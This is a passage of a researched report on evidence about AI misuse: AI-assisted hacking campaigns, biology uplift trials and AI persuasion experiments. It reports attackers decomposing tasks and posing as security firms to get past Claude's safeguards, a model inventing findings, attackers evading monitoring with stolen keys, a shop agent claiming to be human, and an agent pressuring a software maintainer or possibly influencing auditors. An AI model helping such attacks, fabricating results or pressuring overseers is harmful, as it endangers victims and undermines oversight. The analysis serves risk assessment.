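In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had claimed to work for legitimate security firms and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

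People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the short times go together and the long times go together, the operator worked between 3% and 6% as long as Claude, so one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once.

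Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group also built software around Claude that assigned it tasks and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the entire system and the part that took the most human work. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and said it still needed a human operator.

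A capable state service can build such software and a novice probably can't, so in September 2025 it was one of the scarce things attackers had to supply themselves. But by September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that free attack frameworks offered much of the same functionality to anyone who downloaded them, and that several of the groups Anthropic had investigated used them.

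### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

The clearest evidence about less skilled attackers comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet, not through any flaw in the devices.

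AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. At least two commercial AI services wrote the attacker's tools and attack plans, in a quantity that would normally suggest a well-funded development team. The attacker copied the complete database of user passwords at several organisations.

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. When conditions differed from the AI's plan, the attacker could not fix a failed attempt or think of another approach. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the main systems as "well-protected". AWS observed that the attacker then moved on to easier targets.

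Neither the attacker nor the AI services supplied the missing skill, which was adaptation. A more experienced attacker with the same services might have got further with the difficult victims, but this one didn't need them because there were hundreds of easy ones. In this case the number of victims rose greatly while the difficulty of the targets hardly changed, so organisations with ordinary protections such as two-factor authentication would have been much safer.

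### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table describes four of the hacking operations.

| Attackers | Reported results | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted; email records taken from at least eight | Built and repaired tools, ran phishing, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | Chose each target, adjusted the workflows |
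| Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters collective | One breach exposed data from about 200 customers of a software company | Nearly all the work in that theft | Set general goals, demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; several breaches | Searched for unknown flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month | Built the workflows, took part in some intrusions |
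| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and related targets; access to at least 14 | Helped to write attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose the targets, published the data |

Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in these hacking operations. The attackers got these results by helping weaker models.

The cases don't quite support Anthropic's conclusion that state services and small criminal groups now have access to the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent. CyberScoop reported that conclusion as the end of the skill advantage that state hackers once had. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets and GTG-1002 into only a handful out of about 30, but the hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks, while GTG-1002 attacked large technology companies and government agencies.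 Nobody has measured how the two would do against the same victims. In the invented table of three attackers, the state service also remains far ahead of the novice when both use the same model.

### How far to trust the reports

Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence of AI use in real attacks comes from security analyses by AI companies. These companies can see the attackers' requests, which outsiders can't, but they have a commercial interest in what they report. The day after disclosing the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, the AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

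Outside researchers also disputed the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why attackers would be able to get a model to do what they wanted 90% of the time when legitimate users could not. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that defenders could look for, and said existing security tools could already detect the methods it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately with other companies and research labs.

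Tentler's doubt is somewhat weaker now, because AISI's 2026 tests found that newer models can complete long simulated attacks without help. But those tests don't measure how much of the work Claude did in September 2025, and the 80 to 90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate.

Ars Technica also asked what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using conventional methods would have done better. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes a person only a few minutes. The second question, about uplift, is harder to answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. Klein's figure of ten people is an informed guess at the uplift, but he didn't publish a calculation.

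The known attackers are also an unrepresentative sample. People who try a chatbot, get nowhere and give up rarely appear in reports, so case studies make AI look more useful to attackers than it is on average. In one recorded failure, a criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, and never got it. Successful attackers can go unseen too. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker left plans and stolen data unprotected on a public server. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would expect a state service to build its own system rather than use a closely monitored American one, and suggested that GTG-1002 wanted people to notice. If she is right about how state services behave, the published cases leave out some of the most capable attackers.

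In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, combining the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

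After Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. One would expect this if AI often replaces skill. But the score measures how worrying the use of AI was, and they state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation therefore can't show that unskilled attackers now do as much damage as skilled ones. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

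In the same data, about 69% of attackers used the model to develop tools such as malicious programs, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. For most attackers, then, AI did the programming, while a person or an ordinary tool did the work inside the victim's network.

### How much a human operator slows an attack

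One reply to these cases is that the person remains a bottleneck. Operators need sleep and make mistakes, and police can find and arrest them. GTG-1002's operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, according to Klein. If every attack needs an operator, the number of attacks can't grow much faster than the number of people willing to carry them out.

The strength of this objection depends on how much work each attack leaves for the person. In its shorter account of GTG-1002, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each decision took between 2 and 20 minutes, as in the company's two examples, a campaign would need between 8 minutes and 2 hours of the operator's time. An operator working from nine to six could run at least four campaigns a day. This estimate leaves out the time the group spent building its software and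 checking Claude's invented findings, so the real number was probably lower. The number will rise as models make fewer mistakes, even if people keep making the same decisions.

A smaller team is also harder to catch. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance per year of exposing the operation, by making a mistake, boasting or informing on the others. A team of ten then has about a 40% chance of being exposed each year, compared with 5% for one person working alone.

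When an attacker uses a commercial AI service, the company can inspect the requests. After Anthropic detected GTG-1002, it took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them. Attackers have begun to hide from this kind of monitoring. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can inspect the requests.

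The amount of work humans do in an attack is also a poor predictor of the damage. Anthropic reports that in 2026 people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from the stolen data, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches.

Fear of arrest restrains some human attackers more than others. An extortionist has to contact the victim and collect a payment, and both leave a trail for the police. A government hacker who steals secrets for a country that won't extradite its own hackers has no payment to collect and little reason to fear arrest. The need for a human operator therefore protects better against criminals than against states.

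## Biological knowledge and laboratory skill

An AI model can do most of the work of a computer break-in, but biological work requires someone to handle materials in a laboratory, which beginners usually do badly. A model that outscores specialists on written tests may therefore bring a beginner no closer to a working result, although it may help a trained person a good deal. Researchers have published plenty of evidence about written tests but much less about laboratory work.

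### Knowledge, advice and manual skill

Laboratory work draws on written knowledge, troubleshooting and tacit skill. Written knowledge consists of facts, explanations and instructions. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Tacit skill is what people can do but can't fully put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or seeing that cells are unhealthy. People learn it through practice, as new bakers learn how dough should feel by handling it.

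Language models are good at recalling knowledge and giving advice because they learn mostly from text. Textbooks, papers and online forums cover more fields than any specialist can study, and many of them discuss what goes wrong in experiments. Tacit skill hardly appears in this material, since the people who have it often can't describe it. Even with a perfect description, a beginner would still need to practise. The model also gets only the information about the laboratory that the user types or photographs, so a beginner who doesn't notice a problem won't ask about it.

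Advice and skill overlap. Good advice can reduce a beginner's failed attempts, and a video can show a movement that text can't convey. Researchers disagree about how much of laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge.

### Question tests and written protocols

Models have done best on tests of written knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which would be a score of about 61% in biology.

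The models' lead was larger in troubleshooting. Experts scored 44% on questions about common problems in biology experiments, and the best models scored a little over 80%. AISI also tested advice based on photographs, such as pictures of equipment or of bacteria growing in a dish. Until mid-2025, a PhD student from a relevant laboratory gave far better answers than any model. Then models beat the experts on these questions too.

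The format of these tests favours the models. The question writer had noticed the problem and decided which details to include, which may be the hardest part for a beginner. Other language models also marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on checking such markers. AISI notes that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

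Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to real work. In an AISI study, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If a share p of people succeed without the model and the odds ratio is R, the share who succeed with it is

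R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

An odds ratio (R) of 4.7 raises a success rate of 50% to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. "Almost five times" is roughly right only if nearly everyone fails without the model, and the ratio was published without the two success rates.

AISI scores AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It tested selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. A good score therefore suggests that a competent person could follow the protocol, but the people who wrote protocols in the 4.7 study did not have to carry them out.

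AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures or comparison group for these results. More motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, so the correlation doesn't prove that using the model helped.

### Novices at a computer

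In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners more time and a choice of models. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. The models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

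Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5, which is still a large gain. With models, the beginners also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

One study found that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a later study, beginners scored 0.051 on the test with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI models. Experts scored 0.222, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may be less time than the beginners took.

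The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, beginners with models scored 0.253, experts 0.325 and the best model alone 0.492. Some beginners evidently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, beginners with models did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone.

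On a long virology task, the beginners scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, so models gave no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper with the key information, which they suspect left little for a model to add. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak. If their explanation is right, models help most when the hard part is finding information, and less once the user has it.

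About 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. Companies have since tightened their biology safeguards, so that figure may no longer hold. The effect of using models in a physical laboratory is harder to determine, because everyone in the study worked at a computer. Zhang and colleagues call it "an urgent open question".

### The 2025 laboratory trial

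The largest public attempt to answer that question is a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

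Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They were told what to achieve but not how, and could try as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The trial was mainly designed to measure three of the five tasks, a core sequence that represented the work of producing a virus.

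| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all tasks | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

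The model group completed the core sequence slightly less often, but did slightly better on most other measures. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish within eight weeks.

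Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Unlike in AISI's internal studies, participants who used the models more were not measurably more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

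### What the trial can and can't rule out

The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't prove that models don't help, because only nine people finished the core sequence. If three more in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is consistent with a model that cuts the success rate by three quarters and with one that more than doubles it.

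A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at a base rate of 6.6% would require more than 300 people in each group.

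Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They added this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than a planned one. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the rate without AI models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. No effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling (a ratio of 2) are both well inside the interval, but a fivefold effect is far outside it, at least for beginners like these using mid-2025 models.

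The pooled analysis gives an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three independent steps would compound to almost 2.9, but the steps are probably not independent, because able people tend to succeed at several of them with or without a model.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask a person for help, study outside the sessions or carry on after eight weeks, and they had only four hours of training in using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

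The trial's result is also out of date, because GPT-5 came out when participants had only about two weeks left to use it, and the models of 2026 arrived after the trial ended. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models, so there is no direct evidence of whether the modest effect has grown.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

AI companies have to make release decisions without such a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies could no longer make an inability argument. Few had measured uplift in people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, credits only Anthropic with doing so. In Anthropic's trial, groups of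 eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. They differ in who gets the help and in whether the weapon already exists:

- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
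- **CB-2, new weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team could then do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and on 1 September it reached the same decisions for Mythos 5.1.

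The CB-1 decision is a precaution, since Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the marks Anthropic set for two long virology tasks and scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221. These are written or computer-based tests, while the threshold covers making and using a weapon. Anthropic also plans to drop one of its automated tests because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work biologically.

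For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on expert opinion. Specialists used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert might give. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the advice saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4. The company also cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch.

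By contrast, in another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. With a model, generalists made up most of the gap in expertise, at least in planning. The exercise involved only five teams, and nobody carried out the plans.

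Both kinds of test suggest why the user's training matters. Reviewers found that the model gave optimistic plans, guessed some quantities and made errors of scale, but readily corrected itself when challenged. Users who didn't know what to challenge carried the errors forward. Hong and colleagues suggest that their beginners, too, may not have known enough to spot a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question.

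Anthropic made all of these judgements itself. Outside firms helped design or run some of the tests, but Anthropic set the thresholds and interpreted the results. It also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires the model to replace world-leading expertise, which looks harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

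Anthropic was unsure about both thresholds, but it treated possible CB-1 capability as present and possible CB-2 capability as absent. This difference matters less in practice because Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on advanced biology that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

### Whether manual skill will remain a barrier

People who think tacit skill is a lasting barrier can point to the trial, where participants had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks, but only nine of 153 finished the core sequence. A beginner outside the trial would also have to arrange the laboratory and materials.

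But the completion rate doesn't show that poor manual skill caused the failures. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the model group did better. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Those were errors of written knowledge, so a better model could remove some of the trial's difficulty without any improvement in the user's manual skill.

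Those who expect the barrier to erode have three arguments. The first is that guidance is getting better, and AISI's tests with photographs support this. The trial provides little evidence about guidance based on photographs, because 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. AISI's tests show that a model can give good advice when it receives a clear picture and a relevant question, but not that a beginner will provide both.

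A second argument is that outsourcing partly replaces manual skill with writing, at which models are strong. Someone who pays a laboratory to do the work only has to specify it. However, the laboratory's staff can see the order, ask what it is for and refuse it, and the payment leaves a record. The trial does not show how these effects balance, because participants could not get outside help.

Automated laboratories would go further, since machines would do some of the handling. Hong and colleagues say that their estimate may not apply to models connected to such tools. Someone would still have to own or rent the machines, supply them and judge the results. Owners who rent out their machines could check their customers. The argument that automation will erode the need for laboratory skill is reasonable, but it is a forecast. To test it, researchers would have to compare what beginners achieve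 using the machines with what people achieve working by hand.

If manual skill becomes less important, checks on purchases and laboratory services will matter more. CSIS recommends screening both customers and the DNA sequences they order, and extending the unfinished American screening framework to cover public and private laboratories. These checks would apply whether the customer got the design from a model or a textbook.

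The dispute is mostly about beginners, but trained biologists already have the manual skill that a model can't supply. They may lack only advice on an unfamiliar field, which is why CSIS worries more about well-resourced laboratories and capable insiders than about novices. Anthropic's exercises give this concern some support, though only for written plans. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with trained biologists. Even a larger trial in which beginners kept failing would not show how much a model helps people with laboratory experience.

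## Persuasive models that are unreliable agents

Persuasion happens mostly through conversation, so a persuasive model needs much less human help than a model that gives good laboratory advice, which still needs somebody to do the laboratory work. AI systems might therefore become very persuasive while remaining poor at anything that takes days or needs steady judgement.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The evidence did not yet support this forecast. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

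### Why persuasion can come early

A single fifteen-minute conversation can change someone's mind about a policy, and a task of that length is well within the time horizons of current models. The model needs no tools or access to anyone's computer. It needs to produce fluent, relevant text, which language models learn to do from the start, and their training text contains many examples of people arguing.

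Errors also do less damage in persuasion than in most of the tasks discussed so far. One failed step can ruin an intrusion, whereas the arguments in a conversation add up. If three claims in ten are false or irrelevant, the other seven still have their effect, and a listener who doesn't notice the false ones may be persuaded by those too.

Persuasion is also easy to measure. Researchers can ask people for their opinion just before and just after a conversation, so a developer who wants a more persuasive model gets a score within minutes.

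### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and Wagner's group, which includes researchers from Oxford University and AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

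The researchers sought out strong human opponents and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | Extra effect of AI (points) |
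|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI systems. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

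The AI normally replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from volume rather than from a deeper understanding of the listener. It may be smaller in speech, where replies can't be delivered that quickly.

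In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The model's effect was a little over three times as large, but this ratio is less certain than the gap of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The sums were also small, and the results may not hold for larger donations.

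Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money than professional fundraisers. The same model never completed The Last Ones, AISI's long simulated attack on a company network, even though models are strong in cybersecurity.

### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

In an earlier study of what makes a model persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims, and confirmed with professional fact-checkers that its ratings were broadly sound.

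| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

A model's size mattered less than how its developer had trained it and what its user told it to do. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, barely helped. The reply-choosing method took an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model can therefore be very persuasive while being very weak at other tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build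 highly persuasive systems outside the control of the big companies. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because a specially trained GPT-4o chose between the drafts.

The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all settings.

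The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts likely runs out of those it can state reliably and adds less reliable claims.

Listeners did little to correct this in the 2026 experiments. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a developer can have a persuasive model whose claims are mostly true, but the audience won't demand one.

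### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the policies again in September, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

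One conversation with a model does not permanently change most people's opinions. It could still affect an election, because a campaign can choose when to talk to people and needs the effect to last only until polling day. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also different from changing their vote. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that dialogues with AI can shift voters' preferences, but the 2026 group cautions that its own results may not carry over to choices between candidates. The evidence is better for smaller political acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes an experiment in which models urged 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, for instance by signing a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations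 had sizeable effects, but the models' effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated, and information-heavy conversations worked less well for actions. A tester who measures only changes in opinion could miss the model that is best at getting people to act.

### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

Anthropic tested a very different ability in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Willison, the model's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, and it could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

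Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a model they called Claudius run a shop, which lost money. Employees goaded Claudius into selling goods well below cost, especially tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The companies then tried again with newer models and better tools. The Decoder reported that the business became profitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and expanded to New York and London, but that people could still manipulate the model and it still made legal mistakes.

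These anecdotes come from a shop whose customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed playing tricks on it. They don't give a failure rate, and nobody tested that version of Claude against debaters. Still, the contrast with the persuasion experiments makes sense, because in those the model has one fixed goal, at most ten exchanges and nothing to protect. A shopkeeper has to protect its money for weeks from people who want it. The agreeableness that helps in a friendly conversation becomes a weakness there, so a model that is good at persuading people can still be easy to persuade.

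In a later trial, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain on behalf of both buyers and sellers. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 per deal. Sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their worse terms. The trial was a small pilot, but it suggests that people can lose money by having a less skilled bargaining agent without knowing it.

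### Whether unreliability limits the harm

When a model makes things up during a hacking operation, it slows the attackers down because they have to check its claims, as happened to the GTG-1002 operators. Someone using a model to persuade people can skip that checking, because a made-up statistic can still persuade a listener.

A fraudster also loses little when a conversation fails. Suppose the fraudster's model gets money from one person in 200, or five in a thousand. A human would need 233 hours, or about 29 eight-hour days, to hold a thousand 14-minute conversations one after another, while a model can hold them all at once. Most of the other 995 people stop replying, although a few may report the account.

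Unreliability matters more when the attacker wants one particular victim. A company's finance director may stop replying to a stranger after a single absurd mistake. It also matters in frauds that take weeks, where the model has to keep its story consistent and not give in when the victim becomes suspicious. The shop trials suggest that models are weak at this, but a human criminal can read the conversations and step in. People would also have to choose the targets, open the accounts and collect the money, as the attackers did in the previous hacking cases.

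A system acting against its operators would not have that help, though it might need to convince only a few people. Hackenburg and Wagner's group raises the possibility that such a system could influence the staff who audit it. The experiments probably overstate this danger, because auditors can take their time and check the model's claims, which most of the participants could not easily do. But trying to influence someone takes little skill, and one agent has already tried to pressure a software maintainer.

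Persuasive models could also cause harm without any human or AI planning it. The announcement for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025) lists among the topics why Altman worries more about accidental AI persuasion than intentional takeover. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A popular model with a slight political lean could shift many people's opinions a little, even if it were bad at long autonomous tasks.

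### Paid participants, reach and rivals

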